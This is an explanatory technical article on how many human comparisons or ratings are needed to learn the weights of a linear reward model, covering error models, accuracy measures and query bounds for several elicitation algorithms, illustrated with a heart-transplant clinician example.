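# How many human evaluations a linear reward model needs: accuracy, convergence and noise

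## Linear reward models, human queries and what accuracy means

A linear reward model gives an outcome a single score by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. A designer chooses the features in advance, such as life-years gained or miles travelled. The weights represent how much a person cares about each feature relative to the others, and the usual way to find them is to ask the person to rate outcomes or state preferences between them. Economists call the model a linear utility function. In machine learning, the score is the reward that a robot controller, language model or allocation policy is trained to maximise.

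Answering queries takes people time and patience, so it matters how many answers a good model needs. Published figures vary widely. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned six weights from about 40 comparisons per person, while some theorems require thousands. The figures differ partly because of different assumptions about how people err, and partly because of different definitions of "accurate".

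### The model and its scale

Write φ(x) for the list of feature values of an outcome x, and w for the weights, of which there are d. The model is

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

A linear reward model is a weighted sum of features, and each feature may itself be an arbitrarily complex nonlinear function of the raw situation, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*. Once the features are fixed, the model assumes that one more unit of a feature is worth the same however much of it there already is. Whether real preferences behave this way is an empirical question. Researchers accept the assumption because a weaker one can require many more queries. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities need only rise with each feature, finding the outcome that maximises the sum of two people's utilities can take a number of queries exponential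 in d.

For example, a clinician might compare two heart-transplant programmes on two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: life-years gained per donor heart, and access to transplants for disadvantaged patients. The clinician's true weights are w* = (0.7, 0.3). Programme A has features (0.8, 0.2) and programme B has (0.2, 0.8). A scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and B scores 0.38, so the clinician prefers A.

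Multiplying both weights by ten raises A's score to 6.2 and B's to 3.8, so the clinician still prefers A. Her preferences in all other possible comparisons also stay the same, whereas a negative multiplier would reverse every one. Comparisons can therefore show the direction of w, including its sign, but not its length. The distance between the estimate and the truth has no meaning without a convention about that length.

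Two conventions for scaling the weights w are common. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, require non-negative weights that sum to 1, like the clinician's. The other convention scales w to a Euclidean length of 1, which turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.919, 0.394). Zilberstein and colleagues use both. They also orient every feature so that more is better, which means reversing the sign of the miles a donor heart travels. Switching conventions leaves the preferences unchanged but can change the error figures. With d features, an error of ε on the sum-to-one scale can grow to ε√d on the unit-length scale, so with six features, 0.05 can become 0.12.

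### Ratings, comparisons and "too close to call"

A numerical rating is the most informative answer a person can give, if it can be trusted. Suppose the clinician could report A's score as exactly 0.62. Then 0.8w₁ + 0.2(1 − w₁) = 0.62, so this single answer is enough to find that w₁ = 0.7. The answer "I prefer A to B" would imply only that w₁ > 0.5.

Researchers often ask people for comparisons instead of scores because people struggle to assign numerical scores but order things reliably. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) cites the psychometric literature for this view, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the same reason for having labellers compare two language-model responses. A comparison also cancels anything that shifts all of a person's scores by the same amount,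 such as a generous mood.

The survey by Zilberstein and colleagues offers a third button between the two options, "too close to call". The sensible reading of this answer is that the two scores differ by less than the person can tell. Nobody who presses the button means it literally, which would make the scores equal and w perpendicular to the difference between the two feature lists.

### One cycle of query, answer, update and stopping test

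Before the first query, the clinician's w₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. This interval is the feasible set, meaning all the weights that agree with every answer so far. A sensible first query cuts it in half. Comparing A with B does this because the two programmes tie exactly when w₁ = 0.5. She prefers A, so the feasible set shrinks to the interval from 0.5 to 1, and its midpoint, 0.75, becomes the current estimate.

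The procedure next checks whether the interval is short enough to stop. It is not, so the procedure builds a query whose options tie at the new midpoint, for instance C = (0.6, 0.2) against D = (0.4, 0.8). Under the true weights, C scores 0.48 and D scores 0.52. She prefers D, so w₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If every answer is correct, five answers in total leave an interval about 0.03 wide.

With more features, the interval becomes a many-sided solid with no obvious midpoint. In their first phase, Zilberstein and colleagues use a cutting-plane method that takes the solid's "analytic center", a point well away from all the walls. The method then constructs two outcomes that score equally under that weight vector, queries the human about them, and cuts the solid according to the answer. It stops when a box around what remains is small enough. The true weight vector is inside the solid as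 long as the answers are right, so the size of the solid bounds the error.

A Bayesian procedure runs the same loop with probabilities instead of hard constraints. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a prior over w and, after each answer, multiplies it by the probability of that answer under each candidate w. A surprising answer makes some weights unlikely but never rules them out, which matters a good deal when people make mistakes.

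### Four models of human error

Let the gap be the difference between the true scores of the two outcomes. In the simplest model, the person makes no errors. They always name the outcome with the higher score and report a tie only when the gap is exactly zero. Many of the strongest results on query counts assume this model.

The bounded-error model has a tolerance τ. The answer is correct when the gap exceeds τ and may be anything otherwise. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, 2015) connects this threshold to the "just noticeable difference" of psychophysics, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. A guarantee under this model holds even if an adversary chooses the answers when the gap is at most τ.

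With a tolerance, each answer rules out fewer weights. If τ is 0.06 in the clinician's case, her preference for A shows only that B is not better by more than 0.06, so w₁ ≥ 0.45 instead of 0.5. Her preference for D gives w₁ ≤ 0.825 instead of 0.75. She would have narrowed the range more by answering "too close to call" between C and D. That answer would mean a gap of at most 0.06 in either direction, which puts w₁ between 0.675 and 0.825. This interval is 0.15 wide, compared with 0.375 after the two firm answers.

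In the constant-flip model, a person knows the right answer but gives the wrong one with a fixed probability η, below one half, whatever the question. This fits slips of the finger or a bored participant. It is an odd model of judgement, because it makes people as likely to get an obvious difference wrong as a near tie. But Ge and colleagues describe it as the easiest kind of noise to handle, and efficient algorithms exist for it.

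The Bradley-Terry model makes errors depend smoothly on the gap:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y)))).

The sensitivity β sets how strongly the gap affects the answer. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either item, and as β grows the answers approach the error-free case. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) states the model in an older form, where an item of positive value a beats one of value b with probability a/(a + b). The two forms agree when a = exp(βr(x)) and b = exp(βr(y)). Ge and colleagues derive Bradley-Terry as a special case of random utility, in which the person compares true scores plus random noise. Logistic noise in the gap gives Bradley-Terry, and Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which behaves similarly.

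The clinician's two questions show how far apart the models are. The entries give her chance of a wrong answer.

| Model of error | A against B (gap 0.24) | C against D (gap 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0% | 0% |
| Bounded error, τ = 0.06 | 0% | anything from 0% to 100% |
| Constant flip, η = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Bradley-Terry, β = 10 | 8% | 40% |

The values of τ and β depend on the units of the score, and so on how the weights are normalised. For this clinician, β = 10 under sum-to-one weights describes the same behaviour as β = 7.6 under unit-length weights, and τ = 0.06 becomes 0.079. Bradley-Terry answers depend on β and w only through their product, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a person with large weights from one with steady judgement. Some papers write δ for the tolerance, though it more often stands for a probability of failure.

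### Measures of accuracy

A typical theorem guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability chosen beforehand. "Error" can mean at least five things.

The most direct measure of accuracy is the distance between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights w*, or equivalently the angle θ between them. For vectors of length 1, the distance equals 2 sin(θ/2), which is approximately θ in radians when the angle is small. Robotics papers often report the cosine of θ, called cosine similarity.

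Error in predicted utility is the largest difference between the estimated and the true score over some set of outcomes.

A ranking measure is the share of comparisons that ŵ gets wrong on pairs drawn from a stated distribution. Ge and colleagues define errors against the true scores, not the person's answers. At β = 10 the clinician picks C over D 40% of the time, so even a model with perfect weights would agree with her on that question only 60% of the time. In studies with real participants, researchers see only the answers, so a disagreement may be the person's error or the model's.

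Zhao and Jun set a stricter target, requiring ŵ to order every pair on a finite list correctly. One near tie on the list can make this very hard, so they assume that the smallest gap between paired items is greater than zero. Alovisetti and colleagues set a looser target. Their "ε-accurate" ranking may put two items in the wrong order only if their utilities differ by less than ε, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

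Another measure is the loss from acting on ŵ, often called regret, which is the true score of the best available option minus the true score of the option that ŵ selects. Brown and colleagues call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if this loss, summed over the future with a discount, stays within ε from every starting state. Zhao and Jun object to such measures because a model that picks the right winner among three responses has no loss, even if it ranks the second and third in the wrong order. Their objection is fair when the model's whole ranking will guide later training, but it has little force for somebody who has only one decision to make.

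### Converting one measure into another

The score of x under ŵ differs from its true score by (ŵ − w*)·φ(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this utility error is at most the distance between the weight vectors times the length of φ(x). Zilberstein and colleagues ask about outcomes whose feature vectors have length 1, so their weight error of 0.05 guarantees a utility error of at most 0.05. With six features between 0 and 1, the vector can be as long as √6, about 2.45, which raises the bound to about 0.12.

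If every score is off by at most ε, the gap between any two scores is off by at most 2ε, so ŵ can rank two outcomes in the wrong order only if their true scores lie within 2ε of each other. If the feature differences in Zhao and Jun's list have length at most 1, as they assume, any weight error below the smallest gap puts every listed pair in the right order. This condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. In the clinician's case, any w₁ between 0.5 and 0.75 answers both questions correctly, so an estimate of 0.51 does too, although it is badly off.

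The model prefers x to y when w·z is positive, where z = φ(x) − φ(y). Only the part of z in the plane containing ŵ and w* affects ŵ·z and w*·z. The line through the origin perpendicular to each weight vector divides this plane in half, and the two lines cross at the angle θ. The vectors give different answers only when z falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, each θ wide. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) shows these wedges as two arcs of a circle. If z is equally likely to point in any direction, the share of mispredicted comparisons is 2θ out of 2π, or θ/π. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) uses the same conversion.

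So when ε = 0.05, the angle is 0.05 radians and the model mispredicts about 1.6% of pairs. Here are some other values, all for weights of length 1.

| Weight distance | Angle | Cosine | Pairs mispredicted | Loss on the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 0.999 | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 3.2% | 0.005 |
| 0.31 | 18° | 0.951 | 10% | 0.049 |
| 0.50 | 29° | 0.875 | 16% | 0.125 |

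The last column uses an identity from Zilberstein and colleagues. If every non-negative outcome of length 1 is available, the best one points in the direction of w* and the chosen one in the direction of ŵ, and the loss is half the squared distance between these two outcomes. Squaring shrinks small errors, so the same estimates look far more accurate when accuracy is reported as loss rather than as weight error.

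*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates a human working with a robot and counts the queries needed to bring preference error down to 10%. Its linear model's error levelled off above 10%. Under the θ/π rule, 10% corresponds to a weight distance of 0.31 (third row), a target six times looser than the transplant study's 0.05. This correspondence is only rough, because the simulation balanced its test pairs by the size of the reward gap, so they were not spread evenly over directions.

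The differences between real pairs are seldom evenly spread. Suppose the estimate is (0.6, 0.4) and the truth is (0.7, 0.3). The angle between them is 10.5°, so evenly spread differences would give 5.8% mispredicted pairs. If programmes differ a tenth as much in access as in life-years, and the differences are Gaussian, the share falls to 0.8%, because pairs rarely present the trade-off that the estimate gets wrong. Adaptive methods pick pairs that are near ties, which raises the share. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) makes the general point that under an unknown distribution a small angle does not by itself guarantee a small disagreement.

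The rule also requires both dividing lines to pass through the origin. Comparisons normally ensure this, since two identical outcomes must tie, but a person who tends to favour the option on the left has a dividing line that misses the origin. For Gaussian features, *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) shows that if one of the lines has an offset, θ/π is only a lower bound on the disagreement.

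### When weight error and bad choices come apart

A tiny change in ŵ can switch the choice to a completely different option, but the switch loses little reward within the range of outcomes that the questions covered. The loss from choosing with ŵ is at most the weight error times the distance between the features of the chosen option and those of the best one. For example, if the weight error is 0.05 and the features of the two programmes lie half a unit apart, the loss is at most 0.025.

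The second factor causes the problem. Suppose the estimate is (0.665, 0.335), which is 0.05 from the truth, and an optimiser compares the present programme, at (0.5, 0.5), with a drastic reform at (−9.5, 21.5), far outside the 0-to-1 range of every question. The estimate gives the reform 0.89 and the present programme 0.5, so the optimiser picks the reform, whose true score is −0.2. The loss of 0.7 is nearly three times the gap between the best and the worst of the four programmes that the clinician compared (0.62 against 0.38), even though all her answers were correct. A milder version of the problem arises wherever features add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the kind of sequential problem that Brown and colleagues study, totals can reach a hundred times the value of a single step, and the absolute loss that a given weight error permits grows with them.

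A large weight error, on the other hand, may not change the agent's choice. If A and B are the only programmes on offer, every w₁ above 0.5 makes A optimal, so the estimate (0.99, 0.01) leads to the same choice as the true weights. Brown and colleagues describe the set of all weights under which a given policy is optimal. For linear rewards, this set is an intersection of half-spaces, which is a region rather than a single point. At the edge of A's region, the weights (0.5, 0.5) make both A and B optimal, so an agent with those weights may well pick B.

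Ellis and colleagues conclude from examples like this that exact weights are the wrong goal. They argue that questions that only sharpen the weights waste the person's time, and that a method should ignore differences that never change a ranking or a choice. Zilberstein and colleagues still want exact weights, because the policies available to a transplant system change with donor supply and clinical practice, and a low loss on today's options does not guarantee a low loss on future ones. Both positions are right for their own case, and the difference is whether the options will change. For example, if the estimate (0.99, 0.01) is used to choose between new programmes at (0.85, 0) and (0.8, 0.9), it picks the first for slightly more life-years, even though the first has a true score of 0.595 and the second 0.83.

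## Mathematical results when every answer is correct

If the clinician never makes a mistake, how fast a procedure can learn her weights depends on how much information each answer provides and how well the procedure chooses its questions.

### Exact ratings

One exact score was enough to find the clinician's two weights because they sum to 1. With d features, exact scores for d outcomes whose feature lists are linearly independent give d linear equations with a single solution. Brown and colleagues use this in *Value Alignment Verification*, where one reward query per independent feature is enough. Six features need six ratings, or five if the weights must sum to 1. The count does not depend on the accuracy level ε because the solution is exact.

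Independence matters because ratings can't separate the weights of two features that always rise and fall together. A model that gives all the weight to one of them will still score every available outcome correctly, until a new policy produces outcomes in which the two features no longer move together.

An exact probability would be almost as useful as an exact score. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) consider a person who can report exactly how often they would choose one option over another. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, an answer of "62% of the time" means the two options' scores differ by ln(0.62/0.38)/10, or about 0.049. Each answer again gives one linear equation, now for the difference between two scores. Drago and colleagues admit that nobody can answer like this, but the case is a useful benchmark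 for ordinary comparisons.

### A minimum for every comparison method

A comparison has at most three possible answers (A, B or a tie), which limits how fast any procedure can learn, whatever questions it asks. Zilberstein and colleagues prove the limit with a packing argument, which fits as many well-separated weight vectors as possible into the set of candidates.

The scaling convention leaves d − 1 degrees of freedom, so a collection of weight vectors that all lie more than 2ε apart can contain on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) vectors. A procedure that asks Q questions can receive at most 3^Q different sequences of answers. If the collection is larger than that, two of its vectors must lead to the same sequence, and the procedure must return the same estimate for both. Because the two are more than 2ε apart, the estimate is more than ε away from at least one of them. A procedure that always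 estimates the weights to within ε therefore needs 3^Q to be at least the size of the collection, so Q must grow at least as fast as d log(1/ε).

The phrase "on the order of" leaves out constants that matter at practical sizes. With six features and unit-length weights, the possible directions form a curved region whose five-dimensional area is 0.48. A patch of radius 0.1 has an area of about 0.00005, so at least 9,000 vectors fit in the region 0.1 apart. Telling that many apart takes at least 9 three-way answers, or 14 if the person never reports a tie. Exact ties almost never happen, so 14 is the more realistic minimum for ε = 0.05.

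### Bisection with two features

With two features, simple bisection comes close to this minimum. On the unit-length scale, the clinician's weights are a direction between 0° (only life-years count) and 90° (only access counts). To test any angle α in this range, she can be asked to choose between one programme that is ahead by sin α on life-years and another that is ahead by cos α on access. She prefers the first exactly when her angle is below α.

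Her true weights, (0.7, 0.3), correspond to an angle of 23.2°. Bisection tests 45°, 22.5°, 33.75° and 28.1° in turn, and her four answers narrow the range to between 22.5° and 28.1°. The midpoint, 25.3°, is 0.037 radians from the true angle. Wherever the true angle lies, four answers leave a range 5.6° wide, so the midpoint is at most 0.049 radians off. A target of 0.05 radians therefore takes four answers. The error bound halves with each answer, which is geometric convergence. A target ten times smaller, 0.005 radians, takes eight answers, because the bound after seven is still 0.006.

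The second question, at 22.5°, is 0.7° from her true angle, and the scores of its two programmes differ by 0.012. As the range narrows around the true weights, a question with a large score gap would no longer divide it, so the questions have to become near ties, which are harmless only if her judgement is perfect.

### Binary search along each axis

Ge and colleagues extend bisection to any number of features. Their algorithm, which Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search, uses weights that sum to 1. The possible weights form a line segment for two features, a triangle for three, and a region of d − 1 dimensions for d features. The algorithm lays d − 1 perpendicular axes across this region and searches along them one at a time.

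On the first axis, the algorithm finds the plane that cuts the region at its midpoint and asks a question whose two options tie on that plane. The answer rules out one side. The algorithm repeats this until the region is no longer than 2ε/√(d − 1) in that direction, then moves on to the next axis. At the end, the true weights lie in a cube whose half-diagonal is ε, so the cube's centre is at most ε from them.

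Each axis takes about log(√d/ε) halvings and there are d − 1 axes, so the total is O(d log(√d/ε)). Zilberstein and colleagues write this as O(d log(d/ε)), which is the same order. This bound matches the packing bound except for the d inside the logarithm. For six features and an error of 0.05 on the unit-length scale, the search takes at most 35 answers, seven on each of five axes.

The guarantee assumes that the procedure can construct an outcome with any features. Ge and colleagues allow some error in this. If the plane misses the halfway point by up to a tenth of the current length, each answer still removes at least two fifths of that length. They count only queries, not the computing time needed to find an outcome with given features. They also mention the common objection that artificial queries can be impossible to interpret. This is a minor problem in the transplant survey, because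 almost any six numbers make a readable profile. Writing a language-model response with a prescribed list of features would be much harder.

### Cuts through the analytic centre

Attribute-wise search works through its axes in a fixed order, whatever the shape of the remaining region, whereas a cutting-plane method uses the whole shape at every step. Zilberstein and colleagues cut through the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the distances to all the walls of the feasible set. Before the first answer, this point gives every feature the same weight.

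To build a question, the method starts with the outcome of length 1 that points in the same direction as the centre. It then chooses a direction at right angles to the centre in which the feasible set seems to be longest. Moving the outcome equally far forwards and backwards in that direction gives two profiles that score equally under the central weights. The steps are short enough to keep every feature non-negative, which also avoids extreme profiles such as a programme with excellent survival and nothing else.

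The diameter of the remaining feasible set certifies the accuracy only after the answers are collected, so nobody can tell a participant in advance how many questions there will be. Zilberstein and colleagues warn that when the target is strict, further answers may stop reducing the diameter.

A method can stall while still halving the volume of the set of possible weights. Take a square with sides of length 1. Ten cuts parallel to the same side that each halve its area reduce it by a factor of about 1,000, but they leave a strip that is still 1 long, and the true weights may lie anywhere along it.

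Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, find this weakness in Toubia and colleagues' well-known 2004 method for market research. That method also cuts through the analytic centre, and it aims to cut across the longest axis of an ellipsoid drawn around the feasible set. But it chooses the two options by solving two optimisation problems that don't keep the cut perpendicular to the axis or prevent consecutive cuts from being nearly parallel. According to Wei and colleagues, the method works very well in practice but has no proof of convergence. Zilberstein and colleagues do control the direction of each cut, but they choose it by judging where the set is longest from its curvature near the centre, which is only a rough guide.

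### Orthogonal cuts with a known rate

Wei and colleagues obtain a proof by making the cuts perpendicular to one another. Their coordinate-wise polyhedral method works in rounds:

1. Find the smallest ball that contains the feasible set, and take its centre.
2. Choose d − 1 directions at right angles to one another.
3. For each direction, ask a question whose two options tie on the plane through the centre perpendicular to that direction.
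4. Remove everything that the d − 1 answers rule out, and start again with a smaller ball.

With three features, the feasible set is flat and the ball is a disc. Two perpendicular cuts through its centre leave a quarter of the disc, and the smallest disc that covers this quarter has 0.71 times the original radius. In general, each round multiplies the radius by √(1 − 1/(d − 1)) or less. Convergence is again geometric, but the factor gets closer to 1 as features are added. With six features, the guaranteed reduction in radius after five answers is only 11%.

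The method chooses the plane first and then works out the question, which is easy because only the differences between the two options' features matter. Suppose the plane is perpendicular to the direction α and passes through the centre c, both written in terms of the first d − 1 weights. The options must then differ by −α·c on the last feature, and by α_i more than that on each other feature i. For the clinician's first cut, at w₁ = 0.5, this gives a difference of (0.5, −0.5), which is the same trade-off as A against B. The designer can use any pair with the right difference, including one that people find easy to read. All the planes in a round pass through the same centre, so no question in the round depends on the answer to another, and a survey could print all five on one sheet.

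If r is the radius of the first ball, the method needs at most

(d − 1) × ⌈2 ln(2r/ε) / ln((d − 1)/(d − 2))⌉

answers, which is roughly 2(d − 1)² ln(2r/ε). The number of features therefore enters as a square. For six features and unit-length weights, the bound comes to 245 answers for an error of 0.05, and 345 for 0.005. These numbers are high partly because the proof is pessimistic. After each round it assumes that the feasible set fills its whole share of the ball, when the actual set may be much smaller.

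Wei and colleagues believe theirs is the first quantitative convergence analysis of a deterministic polyhedral method based on adaptive comparisons. Ge and colleagues' 2024 binary search also uses comparisons to shrink a polyhedron, and it has a better bound.

The same paper also gives the number of answers that guarantees the correct sign for every weight. Wei and colleagues allow negative weights, and a company designing a product may mainly want to know whether customers like or dislike more of a feature. The number of answers increases as the size of the smallest weight decreases. With six features and a first ball of radius 1, it is 180 if the smallest weight is 0.2 in size, and 250 if it is 0.04.

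### Sieving outcomes instead of cutting weights

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a method with a known query count for their survey, so they used iterative sieving. Cohen-Addad and colleagues had designed it for a different problem, finding the best item in a large collection through comparisons. It applies to weights because a person's favourite outcome of length 1 points in the direction of w, so finding that outcome gives the weights.

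1. Cover the outcomes of length 1 with a grid so fine that every outcome is within ε/√2 of a grid point. For six features and ε = 0.05, the grid has millions of points.
2. Draw a random sample of about 2k grid points, where k is proportional to d log(1/ε), and have the person sort them through pairwise comparisons.
3. Use the sorted list to eliminate every grid point that cannot be noticeably better than the best one in the sample.
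4. Repeat with the remaining points, always keeping the best so far, until about 2k are left. Then find the best of these by direct comparison.

The third step saves queries by eliminating points without asking the clinician about them. She prefers A = (0.8, 0.2) to B = (0.2, 0.8), so to her a gain of 0.6 in life-years outweighs a loss of 0.6 in access. A gain of 0.3 therefore outweighs a loss of 0.3, which means she also prefers A to (0.5, 0.5). In general, the algorithm can eliminate x if the difference between the best sampled point and x is a sum of positive multiples of the differences between neighbours in the sorted list. The sum can also include an extra gain on any feature. A linear program can check this condition for millions of points in seconds.

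On average, each round eliminates at least half of the points. To prove this, we go through all N grid points from best to worst and list some of the sampled ones. A sampled point joins the list only if the points already on it do not imply that it is worse than the best point. Geometry limits the list to k entries, where k is called the conic dimension. Each point that survives the round had a 2k/N chance of being sampled, and would then have joined the list. If more than N/2 points survived on average, the list would average more than k entries, which is impossible.

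Halving a grid of about (1/ε)^d points down to a handful takes on the order of d log(1/ε) rounds, and sorting each sample takes on the order of k log k comparisons. Multiplied together, these give an expected count of

O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))).

The accuracy guarantee follows from the squared-distance identity for loss. The best grid point scores at most ε²/4 below the best outcome, and the elimination rule can add up to ε²/4 more loss. The total loss is therefore at most ε²/2, which corresponds to a weight error of at most ε.

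Taken literally, the bound requires a very large number of comparisons. For six features and ε = 0.05, the formula for the conic dimension gives k = 118. Each of the roughly 14 rounds would then require sorting about 236 outcomes, which takes around 1,600 comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues do not specify the constant in k, and their simulated runs took far fewer queries than this. Using a smaller sample does not reduce accuracy, because each elimination is valid on its own, but it removes the guarantee that half of the points disappear in each round.

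Sieving also works on any finite list of outcomes, such as the results of simulated transplant programmes. A clinician would then compare only realistic programmes. But sieving is then guaranteed only to find a nearly best programme on the list, and the weights may remain uncertain.

The hybrid algorithm that Zilberstein and colleagues used in their survey runs the analytic-centre method first, for at most T queries (they set T = 30). If the feasible set is small enough by then, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it starts sieving from the grid point closest to the current centre, and removes every point that could not beat that point under any weights still in the feasible set. Each later round combines the information from the early cuts with the new sorted list. The extra eliminations need no queries, so the hybrid's bound is the sieving bound plus T, which is slightly worse than sieving's.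 In simulations, however, the hybrid needed fewer queries than either method alone.

Putting d = 6 into each bound shows how much the guarantees differ. The counts below are for unit-length weights.

| Method | Growth | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings | d | 6 | 6 |
| Minimum for any comparison method | d log(1/ε) | 14 | 30 |
| Attribute-wise binary search | d log(d/ε) | 35 | 50 |
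| Orthogonal cuts | d² log(d/ε) | 245 | 345 |
| Iterative sieving, with k from the theorem | d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | about 20,000 | about 70,000 |
| Analytic-centre cuts | no bound in advance | – | – |

The person, model and target are the same in every row, and every answer is correct, so the gap between 35 and 20,000 comes entirely from the algorithms and how tightly mathematicians can analyse them. A large number in a theorem may be a poor guide to how many questions a method needs in practice. Ranking the methods by their guarantees also ignores the effect of wrong answers. In any of the cutting methods, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights.

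### Comparisons that nobody chose

Often the comparisons already exist, and the learner has no say in which pairs people saw. Ge and colleagues show that such passive data can be enough to predict further answers. A comparison depends only on which side of the plane w·z = 0 the feature difference z lies. Predicting answers is therefore the standard problem of learning a halfspace, and a classical theorem says that on the order of

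(d + log(1/δ))/ε

comparisons are enough, whatever distribution the pairs come from. Here ε is the share of new pairs from the same distribution that the model mispredicts.

With random pairs, the number of comparisons grows with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). For evenly spread differences, six features and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 570 comparisons for a weight error of 0.05 (1.6% of pairs mispredicted), up to a constant factor. A weight error of 0.005 takes ten times as many, whereas attribute-wise search needs only 15 more answers. Random pairs become less useful as the estimate improves. Once it is within 0.05 radians of the truth, the two disagree on only one random pair in 63, and every other answer confirms what the model already predicts. An adaptive method selects the pairs that are still in doubt.

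Passive data may also provide no information about the weights. In an example from Ge and colleagues, one option in every pair is better on every feature. Anyone with non-negative weights prefers that option, so a person who cares only about life-years and a person who cares only about access give identical answers. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart, so no estimate can be within 0.7 of both. More data of the same kind would not help. The model still predicts every comparison correctly, because everyone prefers the option that is better on every feature.

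This is an extreme case, and a data set with real trade-offs would narrow the range of possible weights. But if the held-out pairs avoid the same trade-offs as the training pairs, a reward model's high accuracy on them is no evidence that its weights are right.

### Rewards stored in a table

In the setting of Drago and colleagues, an agent passes through H stages, and at each stage it is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. Every combination of state, action and stage has its own reward, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its H rewards. This model is linear, with HSA features that each equal 1 if the trajectory contains the corresponding combination and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to design the features.

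The learner has to find a reward table that orders every pair of trajectories as the person does. The table must at least rank the SA state-action combinations correctly within each stage. With 5 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, for example, each stage has 20 combinations.

If the learner must fix all its questions beforehand, it needs HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them in the worst case (1,900 in the example), which covers every possible pair within every stage. Two combinations that are neighbours in the person's ranking can only be put in order by comparing them directly, since no third combination lies between them. Any pair might be neighbours, so the learner has to include them all.

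An adaptive learner can skip a pair once earlier answers imply its order. The task is then to sort 20 items in each of 10 stages, and the minimum number of comparisons falls to the order of HSA log₂(SA), about 860 in the example. If the person could report exact preference probabilities, 190 queries would be enough. Both comparison counts are lower bounds, and the true requirement may be higher because a ranking within each stage does not show how a gain in one stage trades off against a loss in another.

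These counts do not depend on ε, and Drago and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in their setting. If the learner leaves out a single necessary comparison, the error can be as large as the whole range of possible rewards. Without a direct comparison of two neighbours, the first could have almost the maximum reward and the second almost none, or the reverse. In the clinician's case, by contrast, stopping one question early only doubled the remaining uncertainty.

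The difference comes from which questions can be asked. A procedure can show the clinician any mixture of life-years and access, so it can measure her trade-off to any precision. Trajectories either contain a combination or they do not, so comparing two within a stage shows which reward is larger but not by how much. Even a learner that asks every necessary question recovers only an ordering, which many reward tables share. The result also describes the worst case. Misordering two neighbours with almost equal rewards does little damage, but error-free comparisons within a stage cannot show that the rewards are almost equal.

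### What linearity buys

Tables and weighted features both keep the score linear. The exponential query count arises when the task is to maximise the sum of two people's utilities and those utilities only have to be monotone, meaning that more of a feature is never worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this result with a special set of outcomes.

When the number of features is even, some outcomes have equal amounts of exactly half the features and none of the rest. There are 20 such outcomes with six features, 184,756 with twenty, and about 138 billion with forty. None of them is at least as good as another on every feature, so a monotone utility can assign them 1s and 0s in any pattern. Finding an outcome that both people value at 1 then amounts to finding an item that appears on two arbitrary lists. A classical result in communication complexity shows that this requires exchanging an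 amount of information proportional to the number of possible items. A three-way answer carries less than 1.6 bits, so the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features.

The transplant survey asks about outcomes of length 1, and there are only 20 of them, so the exponential growth is not a strong argument for linearity here. A better argument is that, as the proof uses, no outcome of length 1 is at least as good as another on every feature. Monotonicity therefore doesn't restrict how a person ranks these outcomes, and her answers about some pairs determine others only through transitivity. With a linear utility, the clinician's preference for A over B also settles every other comparison that offers the same trade-off, including comparisons between programmes nobody has proposed yet.

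## Mathematical results when answers are noisy

A method that allows for wrong answers needs more questions than one that trusts every answer. The number of extra questions depends mainly on how often people make mistakes when two options have nearly equal scores. If the clinician's chance of a mistake is the same however close the two programmes' scores are, the number of questions still grows only with log(1/ε). If her answers become closer to random as the scores converge, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the number grows with 1/ε².

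### Bisection with a constant chance of error

In 1974, Burnashev and Zigangirov worked out the version of bisection in which each answer is flipped with the same probability η. Gretta and Price (2023) describe the Bayesian procedure in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. It starts by giving every possible position the same probability and asks about the median. It then multiplies the probability of every position on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − η) and the rest by 2η, and asks about the new median.

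Suppose the clinician gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The first question tests 45°, and she answers that her angle is smaller. The angles below 45° now hold 90% of the probability, and the median moves to 25°, rather than to 22.5° as in error-free bisection. If she had mistakenly said that her angle was larger, the angles below 45° would still hold 10% of the probability, and a few correct answers would raise it again.

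An answer that is always right carries at most one bit of information. An answer that is wrong with probability η carries at most 1 − H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

is the binary entropy. This leaves 0.53 bits per answer at η = 0.1 and 0.12 bits at η = 0.3. Finding one position among n takes log₂ n bits, so noise multiplies the number of answers by 1/(1 − H(η)), which is about 1.9 at η = 0.1 and 8.4 at η = 0.3.

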